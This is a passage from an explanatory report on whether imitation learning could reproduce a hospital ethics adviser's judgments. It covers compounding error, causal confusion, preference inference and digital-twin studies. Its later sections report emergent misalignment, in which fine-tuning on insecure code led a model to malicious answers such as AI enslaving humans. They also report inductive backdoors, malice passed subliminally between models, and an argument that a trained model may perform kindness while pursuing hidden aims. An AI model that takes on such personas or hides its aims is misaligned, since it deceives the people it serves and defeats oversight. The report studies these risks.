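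Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator gets into. Until its first error the imitator meets only such situations, so the chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that the training score guarantees nothing, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. A first error at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps, and adding up over all the steps gives

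expected errors ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

Over 100 steps, an imitator with an error rate of 0.001 would make 0.1 errors on average if errors had no effect on later steps. If the first error causes an error at every later step, the average is about 5, below the bound of 10. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average to only 0.2 in the first case, but to about 19 in the second.

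These are worst cases, though some tasks do behave this way. Bagnell advises reading T as the time over which one mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the whole task. For Ana's imitation, T is close to one if each file is a separate dispute, and larger if a case runs for weeks. For example, if the system dismisses a family's objection too brusquely on Monday, the family might stop talking to the doctors. Thursday's file would then contain nothing from the family, and Ana never ruled on a file like that because she always heard both sides.

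### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

More demonstrations of good driving do little for a driver who has never seen how to get back to the middle of the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore collect the expert's advice in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

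1. The expert performs the task, and a model learns to predict the expert's actions.
2. The model performs the task, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. Engineers add these corrections to all the earlier data and train a new model.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, then keep the model that does best.

Bagnell and his colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. By Bagnell's account, the cloned driver fell three or four times a lap, and extra laps from the human expert did not help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the driver trained on one lap per round and stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

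In Super Mario Bros., a player trained to imitate an expert planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the training data contained no example of what to do right next to an obstacle. Players trained with DAgger got stuck there too, but they then received corrections for that position.

Corrections help less when the learner's actions hardly affect its later inputs. Ross and colleagues had a program read handwritten words letter by letter, and its only influence on each new input was its guess at the previous letter. DAgger raised its accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

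The guarantee also depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. If ε now measures the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, the learner takes at most uTε extra bad steps on average over the task, where u is the most bad steps that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can always recover within three bad steps, 100 steps at an error rate of 0.001 add at most 0.3 bad steps on average. But u can be as large as T when nobody can undo the mistake, and then the bound is no better than before. Some of Ana's cases are like that, since a patient can die without the ventilator.

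A learner may also be unable to stay on the expert's path, no matter how many corrections it gets, because none of the policies available to it matches the expert's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) identifies a condition on the available policies under which such a learner can still keep its errors from growing with the square of the task's length.

DAgger would be demanding for Ana because, even after leaving the hospital, she would have to keep ruling on cases her imitation had already mishandled.

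### When long tasks do no extra harm

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues showing that training with the log-loss, the usual objective for text, can remove the penalty for longer tasks in some settings. This is much more encouraging than the T² bound for language models, which may write thousands of tokens in a row.

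Suppose a learner has a list of a million policies, including Ana's, and none of them involves chance. It sees 1,000 complete cases and picks any policy that matches her in all of them. A policy that would depart from hers somewhere in more than 1.9% of cases has less than a one in 100 million chance of matching all 1,000, so there is less than a 1% chance that any such policy remains on the list. This holds whether each case has ten decisions or a thousand, because a longer case also gives more opportunities to expose a wrong policy. One departure may still ruin the rest of a case, but the expected number of bad decisions grows in proportion to T, not to its square.

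The argument holds only if Ana's policy is on the list, the list doesn't grow as cases get longer, and future cases come from the same source as the 1,000. The last condition fails when a new drug arrives, so the result removes one cause of failure but doesn't help the man with the lung disease.

Imitation is harder for robots, because an imitator can match a verdict exactly but will almost never match a force or an angle exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the imitator's error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where the effect of any small push fades by itself. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady its own system but would destabilise the other, and there are too few demonstrations to show which system the learner is in. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but the expert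 does send commands. A learner that tries to act like the expert therefore has to make some corrections, and in one of the two systems those corrections make its small errors compound. In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands or random ones caused larger errors at first but worked better in the end than any of the learned policies.

This result applies to smooth policies whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the situation. Robot engineers can often avoid the exponential error by having the robot commit to several actions at a time, by using diffusion models (which generate actions by gradually removing noise), or by collecting demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system itself is unstable, no method based only on observing the expert can avoid exponential error. A hospital system that adjusted a morphine dose minute by minute would be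 at greater risk of this error than one that writes rulings.

### Learning the cue instead of the reason

An imitator can also go wrong before it makes any visible mistake, by relying on something that accompanies the expert's decision but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. But when the imitator is driving, it never starts to brake, because it waits for a light that comes on only when it brakes. An imitator that cannot see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

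De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to what the imitator saw. In the video game Pong, they printed that action as a number on the screen. The imitator that saw the number predicted the expert's held-out moves better than one that did not, but played worse.

Wang and colleagues tested two driving imitators in the game Grand Theft Auto V. One received only overhead images, and the other also received the car's recent path. The second predicted held-out data better (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove just over half as far as the first, needed 2.9 rescues on average against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely from run to run, but the other two measures also showed it driving worse.

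Ana's records could easily contain a clue that predicts her rulings only because it results from her own thinking about the case. Suppose a nurse books a palliative care meeting whenever Ana has hinted that she will uphold a refusal of treatment, and the booking appears in the file. A system trained on those files will learn to predict her rulings from the booking, and it will do well even on old files that weren't used in training. Once Ana has gone, there are no hints to prompt a booking before the ruling, so the system starts to override refusals she would have upheld.

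To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train one model that can work with any subset of the cues switched off. They then choose among the subsets, either by testing which earn a good score or by asking the expert about situations where the model's actions vary most from subset to subset. In the two simplest tasks, this found the true causes after a few dozen trials or queries. Asking the expert did not work for the Atari games, and the researchers think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well. A hospital could only ask the expert, because it has no score for whether a ruling was right.

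Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study a related problem in medicine. Doctors respond to a patient's actual condition, but the record holds only noisy measurements of it. If a second hospital calibrates its devices differently, a clone trained at the first will make systematic errors at the second, and more data from the first will not remove them. Bo and Ghassami's method estimates what the expert would do if the reliably recorded part of the patient's state were set to a given value, averaging over what the record leaves out. On partly simulated patient data, it withstood such changes better than ordinary cloning.

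That average is reasonable for a treatment policy, but it would lose how Ana responds to particular circumstances that weren't recorded. It selects the decision she would make most often across all the circumstances that might have applied. If she overrode a directive because of something the patient's daughter told her in the corridor, the method treats that remark as one of many things the daughter might have said, and returns Ana's usual decision.

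Causal confusion has no known general fix. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and observe that each known case has needed its own fix. They found a new case while adding a small corrective model to a large robot model. The corrective model learns from moments when a human operator takes over, and it is trained to predict the operator's action minus the action the robot intended. If it is also shown the intended action, which seems a natural input, it can learn to cancel that action, and it must then learn the operator's whole task from a handful of takeovers. Guo and colleagues prove that more data does not change this.

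In a simulation testing the effect, a robot had to place a soft pad on a target. It succeeded 57.5% of the time without the corrective model and 95% with it. When the corrective model also received the intended action as input, success fell to 40%, lower than with no corrective model at all.

### Equal scores, different rules

In the brake-light example, the cue gives the imitator a better score than the true reason would. Often the two score equally well, and training picks one by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patient records, they trained models that differed only in some arbitrary choice, such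 as the random seed that sets a model's starting values. The models scored about the same on ordinary test data but differently on "stress tests" of how they would behave in practice.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the failure of a program that diagnosed skin lesions partly by the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, including things the photographs did not otherwise show, so the best possible predictor on that data had to use them. Every model trained on those photographs would tend to share the fault. With underspecification, a sound model with an equally good score exists, but engineers have no assurance that training will produce it.

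Ana's system has both problems. The nurse's booking is like the ink marks, and the choice between "follow the document" and "follow the patient's wishes" is a case of underspecification. If the hospital trained five systems with five random seeds, all five might agree with her on a hundred old files and then split three to two over the ventilator. The hospital couldn't tell from their scores which side was right.

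Disagreement among the five systems would at least be a warning, like the disagreements that prompt the conservative imitator to ask. But all five could also learn the same wrong rule because it is easier to learn than the right one.

One kind of stress test changes a single detail and checks whether the output changes as it should. The hospital could write two versions of the ventilator file, one where the new drug works and one where it doesn't. Ana would override the directive in the first and uphold it in the second, while a system that follows documents would uphold it in both. This test takes little work and is probably the most useful one in this section for a hospital, but it requires people to think of the drug before the patient arrives and to know what Ana would say. D'Amour and colleagues also found signs that engineers can push a model towards the right rule without making it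 worse on ordinary data.

### One record of choices, many sets of values

Even if the hospital knew how Ana would rule on every possible file, her rulings would not determine her values, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by two things. A reward function R says how good each action is by the person's own lights. A planner p turns that reward function into conduct, and it includes all the person's biases and lapses. What an observer sees is the policy π = p(R), the complete pattern of what the person does in each situation. Many pairs of p and R produce the same π. Here are four versions of Ana who write identical rulings on every file:

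- She wants patients to get what they would want, and she usually manages it, though she lapses when tired.
- She wants patients to get the *opposite* of what they would want, and her planner is perverse. It does for any goal what the first Ana's planner would do for the reverse of that goal.
- She wants nothing, and simply writes these rulings.
- She wants to write exactly these rulings, including the harsh one at the end of an eleven-hour day, and she succeeds perfectly.

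Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, does not pick out the first Ana. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair. The second Ana takes hardly any more code than the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and reverses it back inside the planner. The third and fourth are probably shorter than the first, because they need little more than a description of her rulings, whereas the first must also specify which rulings express her aims and which are lapses. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the first Ana has the shortest program.

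The choice matters a great deal for an AI meant to pursue her values instead of copying her. If it settled on the second Ana, it would work hard to thwart patients. If it has no idea which reward function is true, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour must add normative assumptions, meaning premises about people's aims or reasoning that observation alone cannot supply. This is true even when Ana explains herself. If she says "I was exhausted, ignore that ruling", her remark is also behaviour, and somebody has to assume that she means it and is right about herself, though that assumption is hardly controversial. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share many such premises, because they largely agree about when somebody is being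 irrational. There is therefore little reason to give up on learning people's values, but a machine cannot learn them just by finding patterns in a record of choices, however long.

### An imitator that never names the values

A defender of imitation can reply that a copy doesn't need to decide which of the four Anas is the real one, because all four write the same rulings and the copy only has to write them too. If it ruled as she would on every file, it would have acted on her values without anyone having stated them.

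I think this reply is correct as far as it goes.

The copy repeats the harsh ruling along with the others because it doesn't distinguish lapses from other rulings. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people often prefer to learn a reward function when an AI has to outperform humans, work in new environments or be easy to interpret. Ana's hospital wants, at the least, an AI that works in new environments.

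The larger difficulty is that the reply depends on the hospital having Ana's whole policy, when it has only a sample of her decisions. At about one ruling per working day, she decided roughly 500 cases in two years. If a file had just 40 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a trillion possible files. Any rule that matches her rulings on those 500 cases fits the record perfectly, even if it differs from her policy elsewhere. To predict how she would rule on files she never saw, the system needs an assumption about which differences between files matter, and for moral decisions that is close to an assumption about what she values.

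Preferring the simpler rule helps more here than it did in separating aims from lapses. Two rules that predict different rulings can at least be tested on the next file where they differ, whereas the four Anas always give the same rulings. But "follow the document" is, if anything, simpler than "follow the patient's wishes", and half a million rulings of the same kind would no more settle the choice between them than 500 did.

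Goel and colleagues, whose imitator stops when rival policies disagree, make this point more generally. If the expert meets entirely different situations in the new environment, even unlimited demonstrations from the old one cannot determine what the expert would do there. They therefore ask that the imitator rarely stop in the environment it learned from, and that in the new one it do about as well as the expert until it stops. Their example is a car that has learned to drive only on dry, sunny roads and pulls over when it meets a blizzard.

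Their guarantee covers only harm that occurs before the imitator stops. That is enough for a car that can wait at the roadside, but the man with the lung disease cannot wait indefinitely, so stopping is safe for him only if a person is ready to take over his case. The method also needs records from the new environment, which the hospital could not supply because Ana has never worked with the new drug available.

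### From racing karts to rulings

Causal confusion and underspecification apply to moral judgment almost unchanged. Both can arise whenever the right reason and a wrong one occur together in the record, whether or not the system controls a machine. If anything, they are worse for Ana's system, because her reasons concern what patients want, which no file records directly.

The problem of accumulating error applies less well to verdicts on separate files. One file does not lead into the next as one stretch of road does, and verdicts are not continuous quantities, so the exponential result does not apply. The T² bound becomes relevant again where rulings affect later cases, for example if doctors treat the system's past rulings as precedents or engineers use them to train its successor.

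Robots have the advantage that their failures are usually obvious, as when a kart falls off the track or a plug misses its socket. But a ruling that Ana would have rejected can look just like one she would have written, and the patient may be unable to complain. Robots can also practise, because engineers can put the kart back on the track and try again. Cohen and colleagues point out, however, that a sales representative's relationship with a client cannot be rebooted and that no simulation could anticipate all that clients might need, which is surely also true of grieving families.

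The karts' steering program, however, had only the colours of some pixels to work with. A modern language model has been trained on a lot of text about advance directives and why people sign them, so it may lean towards the right rule before it is given any of Ana's files. It may also need fewer corrections. Guo and colleagues tried correcting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as it controlled a simulated robot. Instead of retraining it, they only added a note to its next prompt recording where the operator had taken over and handed back control. After two or three takeovers at the same kind of failure, that failure mostly stopped, and on one task, putting a mug in a microwave, success rose from 94.8% to 99.6%.

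Ana might help her system as much by telling it, "I follow directives because they usually tell me what the patient wants." But while the operator could see the mug miss the microwave, Ana would have to notice that her system was following documents for the wrong reason, and she could not have seen that from its rulings until the new drug came out.

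## What language models trained to imitate people inherit

A language model will fill the gaps in Ana's record with what it learned from other people's writing. That may help it find the right rule, but it may also lead it to give the typical person's opinion where Ana's differs. Researchers have built imitations of several thousand real people and compared them with the people themselves.

### Imitations built from interviews

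Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and had an AI interviewer ask each of them about their life story and views on social issues for about two hours. To imitate a person, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. The person and the imitation then took the same tests, which included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and five economic games that the people played for real money. Two weeks later, the people took the tests again.

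The imitations chose the person's survey answer 69% of the time. The people repeated their own answers 81% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's well-known figure of 85%. Imitations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% when adjusted the same way.

The 85% sounds closer to a copy than it is. In a later version of the study, which used the model Claude Opus 5.5, people repeated their own survey answers 79.5% of the time, and predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time. That prediction, which uses no information about the individual, would therefore score about 75% on the scale that produced the 85%. A more informative measure is how much of the 20-point gap between 59.3% and 79.5% an imitation closes. Demographic facts closed about 5% of the gap, the interview closed half, and the interview combined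 with the person's answers to other survey questions closed two thirds.

Imitations given the most information about a person agreed with that person 73% of the time and with a generic imitation, based on no particular person, 64% of the time. Imitations given only demographic facts agreed with their person 61% of the time and with the generic imitation 75% of the time.

The results differed for the games, which measure things like how much money someone will give to a stranger or trust a stranger with. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average, and guessing the group's average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. Imitations given the interview also missed by 0.28, and those given both interview and survey answers missed by 0.29. A two-hour interview about someone's life therefore did not improve predictions of how they would treat a stranger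 when money was at stake. Park and colleagues found that the imitations played too much like rational players trying to maximize their earnings, and suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values turn into behaviour under real incentives.

Ana's system has an advantage here because it learns from her decisions, not from her description of herself. But the interviews also show that more material of the same kind soon adds little. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, survey accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

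### Twins that knew 500 answers

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 people 500 questions each, on topics including their personality, reasoning ability and attitude to money, and later repeated some of the questions. They used some of the answers to build "digital twins", language models instructed to answer as a particular person, and tested the twins on questions they had held back. The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people answering the same questions again and 59.2% for random guessing.

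One of the held-back questions is close to Ana's work. It describes a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Even if every twin that refused belonged to a person who refused, at least 41 people in every 100 had a twin that accepted the vaccine they refused.

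The twins also judged a surgeon's decision to operate the same way whether or not the patient survived, whereas people judged it more harshly after a death. Many would say that the twins reasoned better than the people did on this question and on the vaccine, and they may be right. But a hospital that asks what a patient would choose wants the answer the patient would give, even if it is less sensible than the twin's.

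Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from trust in hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news story. These questions were much less like the ones used to build the twins. The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with the participants' answers.

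| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of a person's own answers to a demographic sketch raised accuracy by 0.002, too little to distinguish from chance. The correlation improved, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and neither did a model fine-tuned to predict human choices in psychology experiments.

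A twin's answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. Peng and colleagues compare this to a forecaster who starts from a general expectation and revises it too little after learning about the individual.

### Why the measures disagree

A twin can get better at distinguishing people without getting more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. Given their full records, it predicts 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point for each person, but the second correctly shows which of them feels less in control.

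A correlation also depends on whether it is calculated across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people, one question at a time, and point out that Park's team calculated theirs across questions, one person at a time. A high correlation is much easier to achieve across questions. Almost every ethics adviser would rate relieving pain above tidying the paperwork, so the answers of a model with no information about Ana would correlate well with hers across a list of such questions. The correlation on a single question, across Ana and forty colleagues, would show whether the model captured what makes her different.

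*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality prediction, runs into the same difficulty. It reports that many models achieved a low average error by keeping their predictions near what is typical. This works because most people are near the average on most traits, so a low error alone is no evidence that a model has captured anyone in particular. Such a model gets unusual people wrong, and they have the most to lose from being imitated badly.

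A person's own inconsistency complicates the comparison further. Suppose a person answers each yes-or-no question one way 90% of the time and the other way 10% of the time. Their answers on two separate days will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which is about what these studies found. A perfect model of that person would always give the more likely answer and be right 90% of the time. An imitation that "matches people as well as they match themselves" could therefore still have a lot left to learn.

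In the later version of their study, Park and colleagues tested group averages by repeating five published experiments on the imitations. The imitations ranked the effects well by size, but even the best-informed ones exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9. A market researcher might accept that, but a hospital replacing one adviser needs the imitation to answer as that adviser would.

All these tests are also narrow. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% concerns recorded answers to questionnaires and set tasks. Nobody who knew the participants questioned the imitations, and nobody followed them over time. Even questioning by experts may prove little about values. The Dennett model from the start of this report was a version of GPT-3, which is very weak by today's standards. In the test described in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023),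 twenty-five experts on Dennett's work saw his own answer to a question alongside four from the model. They picked the real one 51% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.

### When circumstances change

The ventilator case depends on whether a new fact would lead Ana to depart from her usual ruling. *HugAgent* (2025) tests almost exactly this. People answered questionnaires and thought aloud in interviews about healthcare, public surveillance and housing. Models then had to infer what each person currently believed and how that person would respond to new circumstances.

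虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news article about HugAgent, gives results for 54 people and 1,742 test items. The best model inferred people's current beliefs correctly 77.6% of the time but predicted their answers in new situations only 68.6% of the time. The people agreed with their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time. Interviews helped at first, raising GPT-4o's accuracy in new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. Longer interviews did not reliably help, and one model got slightly worse as the interview went on.

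The healthcare results are the most telling. When GPT-4o judged that a person's view would change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time, but it was right about whether the view would change only 49.4% of the time. If Ana's system is like this, it will understand that a cure counts in favour of overriding the directive, but it won't know how strong a reason Ana needs before she overrides one. Her record can't show this because she never did. The sample was small and the test covers only what people reported about their own beliefs, but the weakness it found, in predicting whether a view will change, is the one the hospital should most expect.

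Tests with moral content gave similar results. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that language models could reproduce people's responses at some stages of thinking about a healthcare decision but differed from them systematically on the decisions with real consequences. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models and 47 people filled in a standard questionnaire about their values and also made choices in concrete scenarios. In both groups, the values they endorsed were only weakly related to the values their choices expressed. Following the advice to have Ana tell her system what she cares about would still help, but if she is like most people, her account would not match her rulings very closely.

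### How well relatives do

When a patient cannot speak, doctors usually ask a relative to decide as the patient would have. Relatives have known the patient for decades and, like the patient, have a human brain, so they are a useful standard for judging a machine.

Unconscious patients can't say what they want, so researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to patients who can still answer, and ask their relatives to guess the replies. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers: A Systematic Review* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled such studies. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the review covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired answers, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. The relatives were right 68% of the time. Later work on dementia found similar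 agreement, with a median of 71% across the studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*.

These figures can make relatives look more accurate than they are, just as the 85% does for the imitations. In a study of stroke treatment, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered a clot-dissolving drug. The relatives were right 96% of the time because nearly every patient wanted the drug, but they identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With the answers divided as they were, chance alone would give 95.1% agreement, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

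The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's preferences beforehand helps relatives predict them. In one of the dementia studies, of 50 pairs, relatives who had done so were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, an article about older couples, cites a review and a more recent study that found no significant benefit. It seems that people, like language models, can hear a great deal about someone without getting much better at predicting their choices.

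Results like these are the main argument for the preference predictors described at the start. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Rid and Wendler believed that a statistical model using facts such as age, religion and education could predict an average person's wishes at least as accurately as relatives do. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* gives the usual objection that treatment should follow the patient's own values, not those of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* offers the personalised version as a reply.

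The twin experiments cast some doubt on that reply. Peng's twins had hundreds of answers from each person, yet their responses were closer to those of a demographic sketch than to the person's. A personalised predictor could likewise end up predicting the population's choices without anyone noticing, and a family would trust it more because it seemed to reflect the patient's own wishes. This isn't inevitable, since Park's best-informed imitations were closer to the person on survey questions. The results most likely differ because of how far the test questions were from the data. Few people have written much about ventilators, so treatment choices are among the harder ones to predict.

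Relatives seem open to help predicting what a patient would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using a predictor, though they wanted to keep the final say and some feared that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care. The other five would not use one. They had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen, so even a very good imitation of the patient would not have helped them.

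### A few examples can bring a whole character

The twins learned about a person from text in a prompt. Ana's hospital plans instead to train a model on her rulings, which changes the model itself. Experiments show that training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behavior in situations far removed from those examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were malicious or disturbing, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

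In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user now wanted insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these exchanges did not turn malicious. The two sets of examples contained the same code but implied different kinds of assistant. Evidently the training had strengthened a general character that fit the examples, along with that character's other traits. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found direct support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They located a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a "toxic persona" and could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

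The effect extends beyond bad conduct. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and not enough alone to identify him, and none expressed his views, but the model took on his persona and became broadly malicious.

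This is encouraging for Ana's hospital in one way. A model can acquire values that its examples of a person don't show, because values come in clusters and the model has learned from its training text which ones go together. If 500 careful rulings suggest a humane adviser who listens to patients, the model may give that adviser's likely view of the new lung drug even if it was never trained on a similar case.

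But the views that came with the 90 facts were already in the model's training text about Hitler, and that text contained nothing about Ana. Training on her rulings will bring out whichever familiar character fits them best, and an adviser who has always upheld the directive might look like a humane listener or a stickler for documents. Underspecification, the problem of many rules fitting one record, applies to characters too. A character also affects more of the system's behavior than a rule does, so a wrong guess could change how it treats families, talks about money or responds to being corrected.

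The security-class experiment suggests an easy precaution. If the stated reason for an action can determine which character a model infers from it, the hospital should train on Ana's reasons as well as her verdicts, especially the passages that mention what a patient wanted. It should also test the resulting model on subjects far from medicine. Training on the bird names caused problems in conversations that had nothing to do with birds, so testing on a hundred held-back case files might miss similar problems.

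### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments so far, the meaning of the examples could explain what the model learned. Cloud, Le and colleagues ruled out that explanation in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything else and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then gave "owl" as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Malicious tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

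The trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same model, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let both models begin with the same weights, and let *a* be the small change in weights that made the teacher love owls. For an input x, this shifts the teacher's output by about J(x)a, where J(x) records how much the output responds to each weight. The student now takes a small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error as the measure, its weights change by

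b = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)a,

where η is the size of the step and the sum runs over the training inputs. The overlap between the two changes is then

a·b = η Σ |J(x)a|²,

which can never be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student's weights move in the teacher's direction or, at worst, not along it at all. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They also showed it in a small network for reading handwritten digits. A student that saw only random noise, and copied only outputs that had nothing to do with digits, learned to recognise more than half of the digits correctly, provided it began with the teacher's starting weights.

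The calculation doesn't apply to a model imitating a person, because it needs *a* and *b* to be changes to the same set of weights. Even two networks of the same design don't meet this requirement if they start from different random values, because the thousandth weight has a different function in each. A brain and a language model don't have corresponding parts at all, let alone a common starting point. If the calculation did apply, a model trained on Ana's rulings about ventilators would also acquire her honesty, her patience and her views on subjects she never wrote about, so partial evidence would be enough to copy the whole person. As it is, the mathematics gives no reason to expect that learning to predict Ana would make the model more like her in these other ways.

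A model can inherit from a person only what the content and style of the text convey, but that can be a lot. Park's interviews directly answered only about one in ten survey questions but gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being enrolled in school, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Such inferences depend on what is usually true of people, so they work least well for values that are unusual or that Ana's writing never touches on.

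Copying between AI systems works differently, and the hospital may well do some. Five hundred rulings are not many, so its engineers might ask an existing model to write ten thousand more in Ana's style. If that model and Ana's system were built on the same base model, the system could absorb the other model's traits from rulings that look entirely like hers, and a careful reader would find nothing to remove. The same can happen when engineers train a successor on the system's own output. If the first imitation follows documents where Ana followed wishes, later generations built on the same base are likely to inherit that habit, along with any other traits that didn't come from Ana.

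## Whether a learned imitator could have aims of its own

In those experiments, every unwanted trait came from either the training text or another model. Some alignment researchers worry about aims that come from neither. An imitator could predict Ana well enough to write her rulings while pursuing something she never wanted, and it could stop ruling like her when stopping would serve that aim.

### The alien actress

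Yudkowsky's case for this worry starts from the difference between predicting a person and being one. He makes it in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, and in an online supplement to his book with Soares, *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*. Together they give an argument in four steps:

1. Training on text scores a model on how much probability it gave to the words people wrote, and not on whether it works as those people do.
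2. Predicting someone's next word can take more intelligence than writing it.
3. Training therefore keeps favouring greater ability after the model has reached the level of the people it predicts, and the result will probably not think as they do.
4. When the model then acts like one of those people, a different and perhaps more capable mind is playing a part.

For the second step, he imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by those primes. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying, but a reader would have to factor each product to predict the primes that follow it. Similarly, predicting exactly which mistake somebody will make takes detailed knowledge of that person, even though making the mistake takes no skill.

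The supplement compares the model to an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her worse at it, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Ana's system could likewise learn from the time on a file that her rulings get harsher late in the day, without anything in the system getting tired. People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, but this works because human brains are alike, and a language model doesn't start out like a human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would only perform kindness.

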